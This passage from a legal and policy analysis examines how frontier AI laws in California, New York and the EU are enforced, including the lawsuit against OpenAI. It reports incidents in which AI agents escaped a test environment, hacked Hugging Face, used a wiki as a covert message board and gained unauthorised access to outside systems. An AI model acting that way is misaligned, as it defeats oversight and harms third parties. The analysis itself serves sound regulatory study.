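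The disclosure statement mostly covers who owns and runs the company. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state code on these statements, requires the developer's business names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

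The Act does not require the statement to include the amount of training computation, but the office decides what else the form must contain and could ask for it. That figure would help establish which models the law covers. The office has no express power to reject a complete statement from a developer it considers unsafe, so filing is registration rather than licensing.

Developers fund the office by paying "pro rata" shares of its costs, but the Act does not state whether those shares should be equal or based on some measure such as revenue. If the office's work cost $5 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The arrangement should make it easier to hire specialists, because taxpayers do not bear the cost. It also gives developers a direct reason to lobby for a small office, though they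 cannot reduce its budget by refusing to pay.

The office has to review every incident report from a developer. It can share reports and the summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law has no such requirement. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) argues that New York could share confidential reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Without such sharing, each state might see only part of a developer's record.

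From 2028 the office's annual report must include anonymous, combined information on incidents and any changes to the Act that the office recommends. The anonymity protects companies, but it also means the office cannot use the report to shame a particular developer into improving. The office could still use the report to ask for more investigative powers. Like California's agency, it has no express authority under the frontier AI law to test a model or demand internal test results.

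### New York's attorney general

StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit in the New York attorney general's office will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the Act takes effect. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit.

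Besides its work on frontier AI, the unit will help enforce New York's laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI, work on privacy and online scams, develop policy proposals and give technical help to other investigators. It could easily spend most of its time on cases other than frontier AI, because complaints about chatbots and fake images come from people who know that something has happened to them, while a developer's breach of its safety framework may have no obvious victim.

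The attorney general can learn about some breaches without the DFS office. Spangler reports that James's office issued an alert in September about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower section in the RAISE Act, but it does not by itself protect employees from dismissal.

The RAISE Act has no clause on injunctions, but the attorney general can use older laws here too. New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek a court order against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. Several missing reports could meet that test, though one late report probably would not. The state's FAIR Business Act also allows the attorney general to act against unfair and abusive conduct, as well as deception. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that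 this law also removed a court-made requirement that the conduct be aimed at consumers or affect the public at large. The attorney general could therefore sue under that law even if Birch misled only its business customers about its safety reviews.

In New York, the DFS office will collect the reports and build up technical knowledge, but it cannot seek the main penalty. The attorney general can, but depends on DFS for many of the facts. A disagreement between the two could leave a breach unpunished, especially as DFS answers to the governor and the attorney general answers to voters. However, the attorney general does not need DFS's permission to bring a case, so a cautious superintendent cannot block one.

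Officials in both states have sought outside help to check whether developers keep their promises. In September 2026 Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits for AI models, according to StateScoop. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in May 2026 on third-party verification of developers' compliance. The bill went to the Senate's internet and technology committee, according to the copy published by Smith Moses (2026). Regular audits would give both attorneys general evidence that they now have to get from whistleblowers, subpoenas or the developers themselves.

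## The first enforcement steps

By early December 2026, no enforcer had announced a fine or penalty under any of the three laws. The European Commission was still collecting information from developers, four months after its powers began. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, but under laws much older than SB 53. New York had nothing to enforce yet, because the RAISE Act's duties start in January 2027.

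### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore SB 53.

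The framework requires extra safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards because the framework requires them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

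This defence has two problems. First, OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Second, the clarification came late. OpenAI could have largely avoided the dispute over the framework's wording by amending it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not accept that the wording was ambiguous.

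A court would have to decide whether to follow the framework's words or OpenAI's account of what it meant. Judges tend to read unclear penalty provisions in the defendant's favour, but here the defendant wrote the unclear text. The state's case looks arguable but far from certain.

A spokesperson for the attorney general told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing California's laws, including new ones on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case has followed. If California's one-year limit for statutory penalties applies, the deadline to sue over the release will be in early February 2027. Nolan wrote that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties, but the cap is $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require several violations. One release without the required safeguards looks more like a single violation, with perhaps a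 second if OpenAI's statements about its compliance were misleading.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days later.

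The AI Office first used those powers on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Her statement rules out the later dates in circulation, 29 August and 1 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) is among the sources that give 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing that day, which probably explains the mistake.

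More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Mills gives the same figure for the safety questions, but Euractiv, which spoke to Virkkunen, gives it only for copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients or say how many companies had to answer the safety questions, but she confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered the AI Office's informal questions. The safety requests covered:

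- how the company protects its models from theft, by people or by an AI
- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

Virkkunen said she had not sent the safety questions to every provider because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. Providers therefore have a practical reason to answer informal questions, where a vague reply carries little legal risk. Doing so may help them avoid a formal request, which can lead to a fine if they give a misleading reply.

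The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply will get a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so this is probably the Commission's choice, and it could decide to fine companies sooner.

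The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could matter as much as the letters, because staff and business customers may know things that a developer would leave out of its reply.

### The recall warning and the questions about incidents

On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

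This was only a warning, and the Commission has not announced a formal evaluation of any model, a step that would normally come before an order to reduce a systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. ENISA has no power to punish a model provider under the AI Act, but its results might help the Commission justify an evaluation of its own.

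The Commission may find it easier to penalise a company for a late incident report than for a dangerous model. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but Regnier would not disclose when the report had arrived. The Next Web, cited by Cornelißen, reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it.

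To prove that OpenAI reported too late, the Commission would mainly need to show when the company learned of the incident and when it filed the report. That is much simpler than proving OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI could answer that agents leaving messages on a wiki did not amount to a serious incident, and it might well be right.

In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests, but by October it had questioned both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office's requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

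In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their security and risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, while the Act regulates models on the EU market. The Commission's broad definition of a model would help it argue that the Act applies if the experimental version came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI already sells in Europe.

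The date of the hack is probably a bigger obstacle to a fine. The hack happened in July, so a fine would have to be for something that continued or began after 2 August, such as poor security that OpenAI had still not fixed.

Three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for the Commission's information requests to lead to model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and said the EU should be able to check claims about training computation and test results. The information requests have the same weakness, since the Commission is asking companies to describe their own failures.

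After four months, the Commission has announced no proceedings against a model provider under the AI Act. That is too short a time to call it slow, although it had already opened proceedings against X at the same stage of the Digital Services Act.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. He already had some influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy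 and civil rights law, a list that does not include SB 53.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the hack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored several weeks of signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the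 public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies.

OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but the state would still have to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

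Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with material already public, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 has no penalty for a poor answer to an investigator. The attorney general can ask a court to order a fuller answer, but that takes time.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. That seems to conflict with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and no court has yet decided who is right.

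Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But this is a weak defence to the claim about misleading statements, because if OpenAI did less than it promised the public, its competitors' equal carelessness does not make those promises less misleading.

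### What California wants from OpenAI

The lawsuit combines the Unfair Competition Law with public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, lists what the state is asking for:

- a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law, from each defendant
- an injunction against the practices that the state considers unfair or deceptive
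- an order to "abate" the nuisance, which means fixing whatever is causing it
- the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through those practices
- the surrender of profits from them
- legal fees

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations, as it did in the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum for both defendants |
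|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each misleading message to a customer, if OpenAI sent 100,000 | 100,000 | $500 million |

The first two figures come from the state's allegations, and the third is hypothetical. If the court counted only the losses of control, the maximum penalty would be less than SB 53 allows for one violation. The penalty could be large only if OpenAI had sent misleading statements to many people individually instead of posting them on a public web page.

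The orders could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties. An injunction might require the company to isolate every test more strongly, or to get outside checks before risky experiments. Either could slow its research. Abatement can also be expensive. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California public nuisance case over lead paint in homes.

Vinyas considers the requests for an injunction and abatement somewhat underspecified. In their lawsuits against OpenAI, other states have made more specific requests, ranging from rules on disclosing incidents to a halt in developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. Those lawsuits mostly treat ChatGPT's users as the victims, and many concern harm to children and dangerous medical advice. California's lawsuit covers the public and the owners of the computer systems that the agents attacked,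 so it comes closest to the risks that frontier AI laws are meant to address.

The case may move too slowly to affect the models that prompted it. Garrett Baker, a commenter on the same thread, doubts it will have any effect in time unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial. The pelvic mesh case took almost seven years from the first filing to the final penalty.

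### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

SB 53 is not one of the state's claims. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and the first nine paragraphs of the complaint, which lay out the main accusations, do not mention SB 53. Vinyas does not list it among the claims either. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* also describes the lawsuit as an unfair competition case, not one under an AI statute. Any mention of SB 53 elsewhere in the complaint could only be background, because the state is not seeking a penalty under it.

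Bonta could have included SB 53 by asking for the penalty it sets, or by treating a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. He has not publicly explained why he did neither, but the law's text suggests several reasons.

SB 53 does not forbid careless testing, and the Hugging Face hack may not have been an incident that OpenAI had to report. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the intrusion reached five customer datasets, and nobody has reported an injury. California might argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

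It is unclear whether SB 53 covers the models involved, because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train them. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has complained about SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If he meant this incident and is right about OpenAI's models, the lack of coverage alone could explain Bonta's choice.

SB 53 also provides only for a penalty, while Bonta mainly seems to want OpenAI to change how it tests models. A court could order that change under either the Unfair Competition Law or the nuisance claim. Neither requires him to prove how much computation OpenAI used or which promises belonged to its official framework.

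Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies fits SB 53 best. Breaking those policies would be a violation if they are part of the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53 and the framework covers these models. But they might be internal rules that the company never published. OpenAI's limited answers to the subpoenas may have left the state unable to tell which, or at least unable to prove it by November.

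Bonta may still add an SB 53 claim if OpenAI has to hand over more documents during the lawsuit. If the one-year limit applies, he would have until about July 2027 to sue over a breach in July 2026. The Unfair Competition Law gives him four years.

His choice suggests that SB 53 is of limited use against a developer whose models harm outsiders without causing a catastrophe. Raising the $1 million cap would not have helped much, because the problem is what the law covers and which orders it does not provide for. SB 53 looks more useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders could compare the developer's conduct with a specific promise it had published. The attorney general has not brought that case either.

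## Political and legal obstacles to collecting a penalty

A penalty deters less if the company may never have to pay it. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion, sees a 40 percent chance that California will sue it and win a $3 million penalty. Its expected penalty is $1.2 million. An even chance that Congress or a court will remove the law before judgment would halve that to $600,000. Delay lowers the expected cost further, because at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payment due in seven years costs Birch about half as much as one due today.

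The US federal government wants to override the California and New York laws. It is also putting pressure on the EU institution that decides the fines.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The only state law it singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but several of its instructions could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act:

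- The US attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Federal agencies must consider attaching conditions to grants for states that have such laws.

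The order cannot void a state statute. Under the US Constitution, federal laws take precedence over state laws, but an executive order instructs only the officials who work for the president, which California's attorney general and judges do not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's criminal procedure by memorandum, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. SB 53 therefore stands until Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down, or a federal agency adopts a conflicting rule under powers that Congress gave it. The FCC's powers come from laws on communications, and a court could well doubt that they extend to how a developer tests its models.

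The task force has to persuade a judge, like any other litigant. One argument in the order is that state laws regulate conduct outside the state and so interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, which also helps California. The claim that existing federal rules override SB 53 looks even weaker, because no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers.

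New York's attorney general was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in mid-November 2026, so apparently neither Congress nor a court had blocked it by then. A successful challenge to SB 53 would not end California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because that case is based on older laws.

Federal funding conditions may be a bigger obstacle than the lawsuits. Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce Department's list lose part of their remaining federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows. California's original allocation under that programme was about $1.86 billion, so even a small share is worth more than any likely penalty under SB 53. Agencies may also ask a state to sign a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. If California signed a two-year promise, the time limit for suing, which is probably one year, could expire for every breach in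 the first year. The state could challenge these conditions because Congress controls federal spending and agencies generally cannot add terms it did not authorise.

Senator Brian Schatz and five other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. House Democrats introduced a matching bill, according to *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, from Senator Schatz's office. Trump could veto the legislation, so it has little chance of becoming law while he is in office.

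### Bills to override the state laws

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. The Senate rejected an early attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mills adds that states would have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The draft's duties for frontier developers closely follow the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

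On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as the targets of the bill's pre-emption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. California might argue from the word "new" that duties already in force would survive, but the summary suggests they would not. Generally applicable laws would survive, so the attorney general could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI.

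On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) later cited a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

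None of this had come close to becoming law by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress does not pass by the end of its term on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A bill that fails can still weaken deterrence while companies think it might pass. If Congress overrode SB 53 without a clause to protect pending cases, Birch would argue that the state could no longer collect for past breaches. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If pre-emption began on the day of enactment, neither the states nor the federal government could fully enforce safety framework duties until those requirements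 were in place.

### One federal rule or several state rules

Supporters of pre-emption usually argue first that a regulatory patchwork is costly. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A start-up group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* described compliance on a "paper-thin budget" as a complete barrier to entry.

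This complaint is fair about AI law in general but does not fit SB 53 and the RAISE Act well, because their main penalties do not apply to start-ups and the two laws are very similar. A large developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

The better argument is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a change in training, people in Texas get the changed model without having had a vote on the rule. The policy writer Dean Ball proposes to divide regulation between the federal government and the states on that basis. In the findings of his draft statute, he objects most to state rules on how models are designed, trained, evaluated and released, and favours leaving states in control of how people use them. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match, and a federal law could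 let an official halt a dangerous model, which neither state law does.

The states' best reply is that Congress has not passed such a law. Until it does, pre-emption would remove working rules without replacing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), along with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups, asked Senate leaders on 16 September for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. They also called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, neither of which SB 53 contains.

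The disagreement therefore depends heavily on which federal law is proposed. The FRONTIER Act would be a stronger enforcement tool than either state law, but pausing the state laws without adding federal duties would leave developers subject only to general laws.

### Penalties in the federal bills

Most of the federal proposals count penalties by the day, which would settle much of the argument over what counts as one violation. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) caps penalties at $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. Birch's 60-day lapse in safety reviews could cost it up to $60 million under this bill, compared with a probable maximum of $1 million or $3 million in California. If a court also counted each of the three models separately, the maximum would be $180 million.

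The FRONTIER Act would also close several gaps in the state laws. Its transparency penalties would apply to frontier developers of any size, and prosecutors could seek injunctions as well as monetary penalties. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

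However, the bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the summary, officials could raise it by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. So Anthropic's complaint that the threshold misses many capable models would apply to this bill too.

State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the FRONTIER Act, but the US attorney general could take over the case. If the federal government sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop while the federal one was pending. An administration friendly to the developer could bring a case and settle it for a small sum, and the state probably couldn't reopen it.

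Senators Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Mills reports civil penalties of up to $250,000 "per violation, per day" in one passage and $250,000 per day in another. Three simultaneous violations lasting 60 days could cost a company up to $45 million under the first version and $15 million under the second. In an interview with Grube for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026), Schatz argued that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens.

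Other bills range widely:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a minimum of $1 million a day in 2025 for developers that refuse to join a federal evaluation programme or that deploy a model without complying, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
- A July 2026 bill from Warner would impose at least $100,000 a day on a provider that did not give the National Security Agency access to a model for testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the provider would first get seven days to comply.
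- The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow up to $2 million per violation for failing to report an incident within seven days, with each day counted separately, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

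| Proposal | Ordinary breach | One violation lasting 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | At least $1 million a day | At least $60 million |
| Warner, July 2026 | At least $100,000 a day | At least $6 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $60 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $120 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $120 million |
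| Schatz and Warner, September 2026 | Up to $250,000 a day | Up to $15 million |

A minimum penalty makes the cost of a breach more predictable, because a judge cannot reduce it to a token sum. But it is easier to attack as excessive when the breach was minor.

### Free speech and other constitutional defences

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks and assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer sued by either state could argue that the publishing requirement is unconstitutional.

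Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its product. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A model's release date surely qualifies, but a company's view of whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe is harder to call uncontroversial.

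Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, help developers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess and report the risk that their online services would expose children to harmful content. The law in the second case closely resembles SB 53 because both make a company write down its opinion of a risk.

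California would reply that those laws concerned which lawful speech a website should carry. SB 53 mostly concerns physical dangers such as weapons and loss of control, and drug makers also have to disclose the risks of their products. The state probably has the better argument on incident reports, which are confidential and mainly factual, but the published risk assessments look more vulnerable to challenge. A developer might argue that a chatbot's answer about weapons is itself speech, but that argument is not much help when the incident is a cyberattack.

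The ban on false statements is the part least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The penalty for breaking a framework is more vulnerable, because a court might uphold the duty to keep published promises but strike down the duty to publish them. Developers could then withdraw their frameworks, leaving the state with no promises to enforce.

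A developer could also argue that penalizing it would be unfair because the law is too vague. This argument is most promising where a framework is ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### American pressure on the Commission

The Commission decides on fines for model providers and also runs the EU's trade policy, so the United States has used trade threats to put pressure on it over fines. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. That September, he threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google over its advertising technology.

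In response to the EU's December 2025 fine on X, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

The Commission responded throughout 2025 that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its market and that its digital rules were not up for negotiation. It kept issuing fines, but there is some evidence that trade affected their timing. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera had said to expect decisions on Apple and Meta in March 2025, but they came on 23 April. Reuters reported that the Commission held back the Google decision at the start of September while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars.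 The Commission announced that fine on 5 September, so the delay lasted only a few days.

The evidence that pressure reduced the fines is weaker. The Commission said it reduced X's fine because the law was new, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction was due to legal caution and how much to diplomacy.

The AI Act has already faced the same pressure. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice, but the Commission approved the code that summer. American objections have not stopped the first enforcement steps in 2026 either, but those steps cost the companies little. A fine of several hundred million euros would be a more serious test of whether the Commission will enforce the Act despite US objections.

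Washington would find it harder to object to large fines if Congress passed one of its own bills, the FRONTIER Act. Defying an emergency order under that bill for 120 days could cost a developer $1.2 billion, about the same number as Birch's €1.2 billion cap under Article 101.

### Proportionality and payment in the EU

A company that the Commission fines can argue that the amount is disproportionate. If Birch published its training-data summary six months late and the Commission fined it €800 million, Birch could point out that nobody was hurt and that it had corrected the breach. The Commission would answer that a fine must also deter a company of Birch's size. This defence is more likely to reduce the fine than to eliminate it.

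Companies can also resist the requests for information that come before a fine. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement in its answers. The Commission can still demand facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones. Under the same approach, OpenAI would have to hand over its logs of the Hugging Face hack but could decline to answer whether its security had been inadequate. A company would also have to disclose when it learned of an incident, because that is a fact, so it could not use this defence to conceal a late report.

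When a company appeals a fine in a competition case, the European Commission asks it either to pay provisionally or to provide a bank guarantee, and interest accrues if it chooses the guarantee. The money is therefore normally still available when the case ends, even if that takes years.

Collecting from a company with no assets in Europe is harder. Under the EU treaties, member states' courts enforce the Commission's fines, but they have no power over a bank account in California or China. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Large US developers have little to gain from refusing to pay, because they have European subsidiaries and customers whose payments a court could seize. A developer that only publishes its model weights online and earns nothing in the EU could probably ignore the fine.

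## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

Whether a fine deters depends as much on the chance of having to pay it as on its size. The usual complaint about the state penalties is that a company earning billions will treat $1 million as a cost of doing business. Judged by size alone, the EU's 3 percent fine looks like a much stronger deterrent.

### The expected-penalty model

*Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated law enforcement as an economic choice. A government chooses how severe to make the punishment and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching an offender. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveyed the theory that grew out of Becker's article, and *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) restated it for a dictionary of economics.

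In the simplest version, a company compares its gain from a breach, g, with the expected penalty. That is the probability of having to pay, p, multiplied by the size of the penalty, F. The company complies if:

p × F > g

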